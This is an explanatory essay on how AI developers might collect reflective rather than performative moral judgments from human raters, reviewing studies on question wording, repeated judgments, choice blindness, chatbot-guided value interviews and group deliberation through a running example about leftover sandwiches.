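Questions about other people have a different problem, which is that raters may answer them as asked, without revealing their own views. If the developer asks Marta what most people think, her honest answer is "wrong", whatever she thinks herself. The method works only if people project their own opinions onto others, and it fails badly when a group misjudges what its members think. If 70% of raters privately find the act acceptable but nearly all of them believe that most people condemn it, asking about "most people" would produce almost unanimous condemnation.

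In a cleverer version, Bursztyn and two sets of co-authors asked some participants how many people would *say* they agreed with a policy, and others how many would *truly* agree. The answers were similar, so the researchers concluded that misreporting was limited in those settings. A developer could ask raters the same pair of questions about the sandwiches. A large gap between the answers would show that raters expect one another to perform, although they could be wrong.

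### When the two recommendations conflict

The survey advice comes mostly from questions about the respondent's own conduct, such as whether they voted. A rater who judges the employee is already answering about someone else, so the usual wording mostly follows the advice already. Changing the wording to "you" brings the rater's self-image into the answer, which survey researchers try to avoid.

The two recommendations conflict most sharply when a rater has a personal stake in the answer. Third-person wording is safer for someone who has taken food from work herself, or who prides herself on never having done so. Joel has no such stake, and picturing himself at the bin with the sandwiches in his hand might get him to keep reading after "company rules". This is a guess, since none of these experiments measured whether first-person wording makes people read more carefully.

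The developer doesn't know which raters are like Joel, so it would make sense to assign the wordings at random and ask everyone about the facts of the case afterwards. If the wording with "you" improves answers about the facts and also changes verdicts, some of the change probably comes from raters reading the case more carefully. If it changes only the verdicts, the developer has little reason to prefer the new ones.

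Developers sometimes need to ask two of these questions. *Beyond Preferences (2026)* describes a survey in which 51 people compared two constitutions (lists of principles for an AI system to follow). Participants said which they would prefer personally and which they would prefer for governing AI for the US population. Another 50 people answered a similar pair of questions about single principles. The second question in each pair asks what should apply to everyone, which the table at the start of this section leaves out. Tom, for example, might say that he would never take the sandwiches but that a chatbot still shouldn't lecture people who do.

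### Choosing without knowing who you will be

John Rawls's veil of ignorance thought experiment is meant to keep the personal involvement of a first-person question without the bias. People choose rules for a society without knowing what position they will have in it, so they can't favor themselves.

In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman applied the idea to single dilemmas. They asked participants to consider what they would want if they were equally likely to be any of the people affected, and then to give an ordinary verdict on the same case. These participants were more likely than others to choose the option that did the most good overall, which is also the option that gives someone in that position better odds. In the footbridge case, someone equally likely to be any of the six people has a five-in-six chance of dying if nobody pushes the man and a one-in-six chance if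 somebody does.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for how an AI assistant should help the members of a group. Participants behind the veil, who didn't know their own position in the group, were more likely to choose a principle that put the worst-off first. They were also more likely to stick with their choice after learning their position, when some of them stood to gain by changing it.

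The veil therefore moved people toward the greatest total benefit in one set of experiments and toward helping the worst-off in the other. These aims can conflict, as when the assistant can give either 10 units to the richest of four people or 6 to the poorest. Someone equally likely to be any of the four can expect 2.5 units from the first option and 1.5 from the second, so anyone who wanted only the best average outcome would help the richest.

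Researchers have long disagreed about why anyone behind the veil would choose otherwise. According to *Human pursuance of equality hinges on mental processes*, political theorists say that people want to be fair, while economists say that people are afraid of ending up at the bottom. Weidinger and colleagues found that attitudes to risk did not adequately explain their participants' choices, and that people behind the veil more often brought up fairness unprompted. But *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment by Kameda and co-authors in which the way people divided money among three strangers closely matched the lotteries they chose for themselves. Those who gave priority to the poorest stranger also tended to pick the lottery with the best worst outcome. That experiment had no veil, so it doesn't refute Weidinger's finding, but it suggests that a choice that looks principled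 may partly reflect a preference for caution.

Weidinger's follow-up question is the closest any of these studies comes to testing for a reflective judgment, because participants had to decide whether to stand by their choice when it could leave them worse off. But some may have stood by it only to be consistent.

The veil is harder to use on the sandwich case. The developer has to say who the rater might turn out to be, and that choice determines much of the answer. If the rater might be the employee or the owner, and only tonight counts, the employee gains a meal and the owner loses nothing. If the rater might also be the owner a month later, when staff have started making too many sandwiches, Tom's objection applies again. A rater who thinks the owner simply has the right to decide what happens to the food can't express that view, since raters behind the veil consider only what each person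 would want. Weidinger and colleagues follow an earlier proposal to use the veil for choosing general principles, which are also easier for the public to examine than a large collection of verdicts. In a labeling project, the veil would be more suitable for writing the guidelines than for labeling.

### Facts, rules and verdicts

Another way to keep self-image out of the answers is to ask raters only for facts, such as whether the store had forbidden staff to take food, and have the developer work out the verdict from a rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same labels as asking people for the verdict directly.

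The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they used 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers said which features each item had, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker saw any of the three. Another twenty read the code and said whether the item violated it.

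Labels from workers who reported features resulted in more violations under all four codes. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was often larger in disputed cases. Of the meals on which at least a fifth of the feature-based labels disagreed with the rest, 63% received significantly different labels from the two groups.

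Part of this could come from combining three answers. If a worker wrongly sees each feature 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$$

But that can't be the whole explanation, because workers judging violations also reported seeing fewer of the features themselves in 11 of 12 cases. Telling the first group what the features were for, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap. It also didn't matter whether workers gave their verdict before or after listing the features, or whether the question was about breaking the code or complying with it.

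Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge, because a mistaken accusation, unlike a factual mistake, may hurt someone. They don't claim that either group was wrong, and the experiment can't show which answers were more reflective. People may have been more careful when they knew that a verdict depended on them, or merely more reluctant to condemn.

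The gap carried over to AI models trained on each set of labels and tested against people's direct judgments. Models trained on feature reports were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from randomizing 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For online comments, training a small model on direct judgments instead of feature reports improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a much larger model still trained on feature reports improved it by only 2.1%.

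Even the direct question in this experiment was about a rule, not about right and wrong. The sandwich case needs three questions: whether the store forbade staff to take the food, whether the employee broke that rule, and whether she did anything wrong. Marta and Tom would both answer yes to the first and probably to the second, but they privately disagree about the third. A developer who asked only the first question and inferred the other answers from it would record that everyone thought the employee did something wrong.

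Someone who reuses the labels can't tell from the word "violation" which of these questions the raters answered. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the exact wording of the questions with any dataset.

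## Repeated judgments in AI feedback data

A developer can also give the same case to the same rater again a few days later, and keep, weight or drop the rater's judgments according to whether they stay the same. The main studies are about kidney transplants, and two others use the kind of data that chatbots are trained on.

### How often people answer differently

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants were given five facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list and years of life the transplant would add. They judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognize.

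The researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average.

On three pairs where almost everyone agreed, average stability was at least 99%. On three contentious pairs it was between 86% and 88%. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six. In the smaller study, with 19 participants, stability was 90% on the one pair that proved contentious. (The paper's abstract puts instability on contentious pairs at 10–18%, but its tables imply 10–14%.)

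These figures are higher than the rate at which people would give the same answer in a second survey. Someone with 86% stability departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, but two of their answers will differ if just one of them is a departure. The reported averages and spreads imply that the same person's two answers to a contentious pair would differ roughly a fifth of the time.

After each choice, a window asked participants to confirm it, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Asking for immediate confirmation is therefore a poor substitute for repeating the question later.

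*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions about 45 hours apart. Participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient. Trolley-style dilemmas produced similar results. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Boerstler and colleagues found that 8–20% of participants switched sides when asked again about a week later.

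Paid raters might be less stable than this, because many of the less committed participants dropped out. Only a third of the 1,227 people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks finished three sessions. But a list of numbers about a patient is easy to forget, whereas raters would probably remember the supermarket sandwiches and might repeat their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent.

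### Why answers change

Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause of unstable answers. On the contentious pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, answers that departed from a participant's usual choice took longer, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6. Participants also changed their answers more often when their other answers implied they saw the two patients as nearly equal. Discarding the fastest answers would therefore do little to remove the unstable ones.

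Someone who finds two patients equally deserving may choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday while still considering them tied. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about where a person draws the line, so a developer who drops every unstable answer loses some of the most informative cases. Offering raters an "unsure" option, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would at least let them say they can't choose.

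Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in the rule each participant was following. They fitted a simple model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the models. They then split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and of their rules. Both were relatively stable for 147 participants and relatively unstable for 153. For the other 104, only one of the two was relatively stable.

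Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and started taking a shortcut, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues say that people's choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

In a similar comparison by Boerstler and colleagues, models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions agreed on 80% of possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. People therefore seemed to agree with their own earlier answers only slightly more than with other people's. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since models of a fixed artificial rule agreed on only 89% of pairs.

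### What instability does to a trained model

Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each participant's answers and tested it on other answers from the same person. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people with unstable answers and rules than for people with stable ones. When they trained one language model on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points.

These gaps don't mean the models learned the wrong values. If a participant departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, even a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time.

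Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of bad labels on reward models by reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset of paired chatbot replies. Reversing a random 10% lowered a reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer could easily miss.

When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on the closest calls, the smaller of two reward models changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% on the clearest cases. Unstable verdicts also cluster on close calls, so they may fall where wrong labels affect the model most. But Wu reversed every label in the group, while a rater who wavers still gives her usual answer most of the time, so the effect in practice is probably smaller.

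### Dropping inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping the most inconsistent raters from the *PluriHarms* dataset (2026) reversed the majority verdict on whether a request to a chatbot was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The raters were people in the United States who scored English-language requests, not the chatbot's replies, from 0 to 100 for harm.

"Inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here, because nobody in this dataset judged the same request twice. The researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

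$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's own scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme are as scattered as the same number of randomly selected scores. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a much lower ratio as a sign of stable preferences.

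A thoughtful rater can do badly on this measure. Suppose a theme about theft contains five requests, ranging from one about leftover sandwiches to one about armed robbery. One rater scores them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, a variance of 14. Another scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, a variance of 1,170. If random sets of either rater's scores have an average variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.01 and 1.17. The second rater counts as highly inconsistent, although she may be distinguishing minor thefts from serious ones and might give the same scores next week.

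Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable judgments tend to be lenient, but some of this link may come from how consistency is measured. A severe rater who scores almost all harmful questions near 100 and harmless ones near 0 will look consistent, because their scores vary little within the harmful themes and a lot within the random sets.

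To see how much the choice of raters matters, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five. A request counted as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half differed on 11. The researchers don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, or report the effect of dropping half the raters at random. The simulation supports the conclusion that some majority verdicts depend on who is on the panel, but it doesn't show that the more consistent raters were more reflective. The researchers also leave open whether filtering out less consistent raters would improve a reward model.

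The researchers did find true repeats in another dataset, PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot replies. One person scored the same friendly answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them. But only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, so the sample provides little evidence about moral judgments.

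Developers could collect better evidence by following Ghafouri and colleagues' suggestion to repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. The developer could then give more weight to consistent raters without dropping the others.

The recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater is enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but not to rank careful raters. With 20 repeats, the estimate for a rater who agrees with herself 85% of the time has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so she could easily appear less stable than someone whose true rate is 75%.

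### Three raters on two days

Suppose Marta, Joel and Tom judge the sandwich case on Monday and again on Thursday, still under their own names.

| Rater | Monday | Thursday | Private view on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable, but she doesn't want the client to know |
| Joel | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable, because he has now noticed that the food was going in the bin |
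| Tom | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The developer sees only the labels, and could combine them in three ways.

| Answers the developer keeps | Labels | Share saying "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 6 | 83% |
| Only answers from raters who gave the same verdict twice | 4 | 100% |
| Only Thursday's answers | 3 | 67% |

On Thursday, only one of the three raters privately thinks the act was wrong, so the true figure is 33%. Keeping only stable answers gives the worst estimate, because it removes the one rater who learned something and keeps Marta's performative answer. Thursday's answers give the closest estimate, but they still include Marta's performative one.

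Priya, unlike Joel, has no view and happens to click "wrong" on Monday and "acceptable" on Thursday. If she took Joel's place, the labels and percentages would stay the same, but the developer should drop the unstable answers, because her second click is no more considered than her first. If she had clicked in the opposite order, keeping only Thursday's answers would have given 100%.

If a rater changes a verdict when asked again, the first verdict is unlikely to be a reflective judgment, since the rater didn't stand by it, but the second may be. Asking a third or fourth time under the same conditions won't help separate reflective verdicts from performances. The developer would also have to change the audience, for example by having a random half of the raters answer the second time under codes that the client can't trace. If more raters in that half switched to "acceptable" than in the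 other half, some of the original verdicts were probably performances.

### Asking raters why

Asking Joel and Priya why they changed their answers is the obvious way to distinguish them, and Keswani and colleagues call for developers to collect this kind of information. But Wu's experiment on choice blindness, in which people don't notice that someone has swapped their choice, suggests that written reasons are weak evidence.

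Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and had each person compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies and choose the better one in each. After some choices, Wu showed them one of the two replies on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for an explanation. Four times per person, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

Participants failed to point out the swap 91% of the time, and 39 of the 50 never did. AI models classified all 200 explanations, and Wu reports checking the classifications manually:

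- 9% pointed out the swap.
- 34.5% matched the reply the participant had really chosen.
- 21% matched the swapped reply.
- 35.5% were too vague to match either.

One participant had chosen a reply that connected Lucifer's name with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

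Explanations from people who didn't report the swap were no different in length or timing from those for genuine choices, so a developer can't filter out the false ones by discarding short or quick explanations. A specific, sensible reason doesn't prove that someone reflected either, because about a fifth of the explanations fitted a choice the person had never made.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that people's reasons are generally made up. More than a third of the explanations matched the original choice despite the swap. Some participants may also have noticed the swap but kept quiet. Nine who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards, and they may not have wanted to tell a client that its website was broken.

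Their preferences were probably weak too, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People seem to notice reversals more often when the opinion is moral. Wu reports that participants in the moral survey by Hall and colleagues detected between a third and a half of the reversals at the time. Reasons for a verdict on the sandwiches may therefore be more trustworthy than reasons for preferring a chatbot reply, but they could still be wrong.

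Stable raters don't necessarily understand their own judgments better. Keswani and colleagues asked participants how much each fact about the patients had influenced them. The ratings matched participants' choices less well among those with stable answers, probably because they relied on only a few facts but rated many as important. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the facts or described their strategy in words.

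When a developer shows a rater the same case again, it should hide the rater's earlier verdict. A rater who sees that verdict may defend it, even if it was recorded wrongly. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped choice as their own later made choices that fitted it, so a recording error could change the opinion the developer is trying to measure.

Questions about the facts of the case are more useful here than questions about motives. If Joel doesn't know on Monday what will happen to the sandwiches but answers correctly on Thursday, the developer can plausibly explain his new verdict without relying on his account of his own thinking.

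A third round the following week would also help. If Joel has learned something, he should still say "acceptable", while Priya, clicking at random, would go back to "wrong" half the time. One case can't distinguish them, but over ten changed verdicts Joel should keep nearly all of his new answers and Priya about five. Keswani and colleagues' data would suit this test because some participants judged the same pair ten times. But a rater who had settled on a shortcut out of tiredness would also pass the test.

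## Studies of guided interviews and group discussion

Asking Joel about the sandwiches on several days gives him more time to think, but no new information or arguments. A developer could instead have a chatbot interview him about the case, or let him discuss it with other raters. Researchers have built chatbot interviews specifically to collect people's values for AI systems. Most of the evidence on group discussion comes from studies of moral dilemmas and political questions.

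### From a verdict to the value behind it

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation, which asks people what an AI system should pay attention to rather than which answer is right. The study, supported by OpenAI, had 500 participants recruited through Prolific, who were representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation.

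Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl was considering an abortion, a parent had a ten-year-old who refused to do homework, or someone wanted to know what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The procedure then had four steps:

1. A chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider when answering. If the participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects. It could also ask about a time when the participant lived by the value, or about someone they admired.
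2. The chatbot set aside considerations that were only a means to something else. It wrote up the rest as a "values card", which has a title and a short list of things to attend to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied.
3. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.
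4. If most participants agreed that a change made someone wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows together form the moral graph.

Here, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if it clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one.

To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. In a simple version, the score of a value $v$ is

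$$s(v) = 0.15 + 0.85\sum_{u \to v}\frac{s(u)}{n(u)}$$

where the sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $n(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$. Suppose participants judge "respect the owner's wishes" wiser than "follow the rules", and "weigh the owner's wishes against the waste" wiser than "respect the owner's wishes". The last two values have each won one comparison, but the scores are 0.15 for following the rules, 0.28 for respecting the owner's wishes and 0.39 for weighing them against the waste. The top value gets some credit for beating "follow the rules", although nobody compared the two directly.

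Nearly all participants (97%) finished with a values card, and the median time for the process was 15 minutes. The graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which the arrows contradicted one another. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their value's position was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values.

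Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the graph would rank values higher when they came from people with relevant experience. In 60 of the abortion conversations, the participant had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants named most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people's judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because it concerns one value that came up in about 13 conversations.

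Participants' satisfaction with the process doesn't show that it made them more reflective. To test that, the researchers would have needed to compare judgments made with and without the interview. Approval of an AI-written card is also weak evidence, because many of Wu's participants explained a choice they had never made. Letting people edit the card helps only if they notice its mistakes.

The interview can also produce agreement by changing the question. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes participants who were asked about a girl considering an abortion and first gave answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflection, they considered whether she could consult trusted mentors and connect the choice with her own faith and conscience. People who support abortion rights could endorse those considerations too and still disagree with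 these participants about abortion.

In the sandwich case, Marta and Tom might similarly agree that a chatbot should help the employee think about waste and fairness to her employer. That guidance is useful for writing a reply, but it doesn't settle whether she may take the food. Tom's worry about staff making too many sandwiches might not reach his card, because the chatbot interviewing him could set it aside as merely practical.

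In 2024 the team said it was training a model on a larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred that model. In his funding proposal, *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned an evaluation by crowd workers. The funding page lists the project as complete, but his final report there gives no results. Edelman and colleagues (2025) present the moral graph as an early example of a broader approach that they call "still mostly theoretical". They argue for a research program and do not report a new trial. Since mid-2025 the team's organization, the Meaning Alignment Institute, has published mostly about economic institutions and the character of AI models.

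### Predicting a participant's own labels

Blair, Larson and Law's *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) measured the effect of a guided conversation by comparing it with a version without reflection. Their system builds a separate reward model for each person so that it can represent people who disagree.

Thirty participants from the University of Waterloo took part in two studies. In the first, 21 of them watched a computer-controlled character gather apples on a small grid, where the character and three neighbors each owned an orchard. They then judged whether the character behaved respectfully. In the second, the other nine decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

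The system showed each participant a few varied examples and asked for a judgment and an explanation. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider. Participants responded to these suggestions. They could also go back and explain the examples again, but only seven did so in the first study and one in the second.

Next, the system looked for a further example that it found hard to classify. If $p_1$ is the probability it assigns to "respectful" and $p_0$ the probability it assigns to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is

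$$U = 1 - \lvert p_1 - p_0 \rvert$$

An example with probabilities of 55% and 45% has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one with 95% and 5% has an uncertainty of 0.1. The system therefore asked about the first. Finally, a language model read the whole conversation and predicted how the participant would judge new cases.

After the conversation, each participant labeled 50 cases. Accuracy measures how well the system's predictions matched 20 of the participant's labels. The table compares the system with a version that saw participants' explanations but not the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on labels alone.

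| Source of the predictions | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| 30 labels from the same participant | 59% | 79% |
| 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue improved accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second. With nine participants in the second study, the data are consistent with a gain of anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

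These gains show that the dialogue helped a language model predict people's labels, but not that it made the labels more reflective, because everyone had the dialogue before labeling. Suppose the system suggests that a respectful character would pick up garbage, and a participant adopts the idea out of politeness. His later labels will follow the suggestion, so the version of the model given the dialogue will predict them better than the version without it. Steering the participant would therefore raise measured accuracy. A comparison group that labeled the cases without the dialogue would show how much the dialogue changed people's judgments.

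In the self-driving study, the dialogue also took longer than labeling. It averaged about 18 minutes, while participants labeled all 50 cases in about 12. At that speed, 30 labels take around seven minutes, and a simple network trained on that many labels was 14 points more accurate than the dialogue system. The dialogue did better on respect, where participants had very different ideas of what the word meant. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a much weaker language model than current ones, so a newer system might need less help.

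### The cost of reflecting on oneself

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to think about how their own lives affected their judgments, a practice the researchers call reflexive annotating. Thirty Prolific workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they reread both texts, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, and explained which parts of their identity had shaped each reaction. Five workers later gave hour-long interviews.

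Some workers noticed more on the second reading. One had called the job advertisement "very fair", then realized that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who were just as fluent. Others wrote that they knew little about what disabled people or ethnic minorities go through.

The study had no comparison group, so these changes may have come from rereading the texts rather than from thinking about identity. The researchers had also filled both texts with cues about fairness and asked workers to look for them. A developer who saved only the original ratings would still have recorded "very fair".

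The task upset some workers. One man said that remembering parts of his childhood could be "a little bit emotional". A white woman said she felt guilty about her advantages, and another worker felt uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she was reassured that Prolific would not pass it on. Some workers gave very short or irrelevant answers. Arzberger and colleagues interpret these answers as a decision to hold back from a demanding task, but they could also come from someone like Priya, who was never engaged with the task.

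The researchers report that the prompts led "at times" to "performative engagement", which is unsurprising because the task gives raters more to perform. Marta already wants to look honest about the sandwiches, and now she must also give an account of who she is and what she has learned from it that reflects well on her. Anonymity reassured some workers, but detailed personal histories make people easier to identify.

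Workers took an average of 32 minutes to produce two ratings, which comes to about £4.80 per worker at the study's rate of £9 an hour. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases.

### When the interviewer supplies the answer

An interviewer that suggests considerations can help raters reflect, but it can also steer them toward a particular judgment. Five of the 21 participants in Blair and colleagues' first study reconsidered or revised their idea of respect after seeing the system's suggestions. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the project, gives a simplified example of what the system might write. The system infers that the participant cares whether the character stays in its own orchard, then suggests considering whether the character "steals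 apples from other agents". Few people would call stealing respectful, so the word "steals" already implies that the behavior is disrespectful.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that AI-written arguments for and against an answer swayed people's ratings of how plausible it was. Those ratings were less personal than moral judgments, but raters may be at least as open to suggestion about a moral case they have never considered.

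The third step of Moral Graph Elicitation has this problem. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can influence people. The near-absence of loops in the graph doesn't rule out strong influence, because GPT-4 also selected which changes to write about.

Reversing the stories would test this. Suppose a random half of participants reads about someone who moves from "follow the rules" to "avoid waste", and 70% say she became wiser. The other half reads about the opposite change, and 60% say the same. Since 70% and 60% add up to 130%, at least 30% of people would apparently have approved of whichever story they read, so their answers would depend more on GPT-4's writing than on their values.

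Edelman and colleagues warn that long conversations with an AI system make it hard to distinguish preferences people would have reported anyway from suggestions they merely accepted. They direct this criticism at methods that store values as ordinary text, and they argue that the structure of a values card gives some protection. But a chatbot writes the card too, and the card's structure doesn't show whether an idea came from the person or the chatbot.

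A developer could test a chatbot interviewer in the same way as a slanted introduction. The chatbot would raise the waste with half the raters and Tom's worry with the other half, and the developer would check whether each group's verdicts shift toward the consideration it heard. Raising both with everyone would be fairer, but the developer would still be choosing which considerations to mention, so it would be worth asking raters for their own reasons before the chatbot offers any.

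### What groups agree to

Other raters can also raise considerations Joel missed, and they are less likely than a single chatbot to give everyone the same ones. But they are also an audience, and if Marta hides her opinion from a client she has never met, she may hide it from two colleagues waiting for her to speak.

One experiment suggests that people in moral discussions consent to group verdicts they do not necessarily believe. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) quotes the main findings of Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami. Groups that had to agree on a verdict were more willing than individuals to accept harm for the greater good, and their members were less stressed than people who judged alone. Yet the discussion did not change the members' individual judgments. A developer who recorded only the group's verdict would have mistaken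 their consent for a change of mind.

Discussion doesn't always make people more likely to favor the greater good. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 119 people favored it in 52.9% of their intuitive verdicts, 43.7% of their verdicts after deliberation and 37.0% of their verdicts in a group discussion. Some of the decline could come from judging dilemmas repeatedly, since the same people took part in all three conditions.

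*Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision-Making* also found that adults were less likely to choose the greater good in a group than alone. Adolescents made similar choices overall in both settings, largely because some switched toward action while others switched away from it. A developer who compared only the averages would have concluded that discussion had no effect on adolescents.

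How a group reaches agreement may also have little to do with who has thought hardest. *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* reports two studies, with 3,288 and 582 participants, in which groups of three discussed whether controversial actions were acceptable. Groups that agreed often contained people with extreme but uncertain views and one person who was confident in a moderate view. These confident moderates had the most influence on the group's verdict. They may have been good mediators, but their confidence doesn't show that they had reflected, since a rater who answers within seconds may also be confident.

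*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studied groups discussing how to divide money between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus after the discussion, but participants clearly preferred having one to having none. This is another reason not to judge a procedure by how much people like it.

### Reasons without an audience

The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to keep the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to take part in moderated discussions and question experts. The groups don't have to reach a consensus, and participants answer the final survey confidentially.

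In the 2019 project America in One Room, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Fishkin and his co-authors reported in 2021 that participants' views on policy became much less polarized, compared with a control group that answered the same surveys without attending. Because the final answers were confidential, the result is better evidence of changed opinions than a group verdict would be. But participants also read briefing materials and listened to experts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talking to one another.

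An experiment within an earlier deliberative poll in New Haven came closer to isolating the effect of discussion. Half the participants discussed airport expansion before revenue sharing between towns, and the other half discussed them in the opposite order, so the researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had not yet discussed it. Discussion had an appreciable effect, mainly on revenue sharing, which had received much less public attention. Raters might likewise learn more from discussing an unfamiliar case than from discussing a much-debated issue like abortion.

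The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and their co-authors described in 2024, goes further by removing direct conversation. Each member of a small group writes an opinion privately. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, the members rate and criticize them, and the model writes a revised version. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators. Participants' positions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions directly.

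This suggests that people can influence one another without debating face to face. But their views can converge without their thinking improving. The researchers trained the system to write statements that groups would approve of, and support for the majority position grew during the process. Tom could be the only person in his group who objects to taking the sandwiches and still have thought about it most carefully.

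AI developers have used both surveys and deliberation to gather public opinion. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should respond to questions involving values, and compared their answers with its own published rules. Participants answered individually, so the survey couldn't measure how discussion would have changed their views. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University organized a deliberative poll on chatbots that compared opinions before and after discussion, but it asked about general principles rather than for labels on individual cases.

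*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a labeling system in which crowd workers who disagree, for example about whether a comment is toxic, meet one or two others online and write a guideline together. The researchers then add these guidelines to the instructions for later raters, who benefit from the discussion without having to defend themselves in it. But if Marta reads a guideline on how to judge leftover food, she also learns which answer the client wants. Passing on the arguments without the conclusion would be safer.

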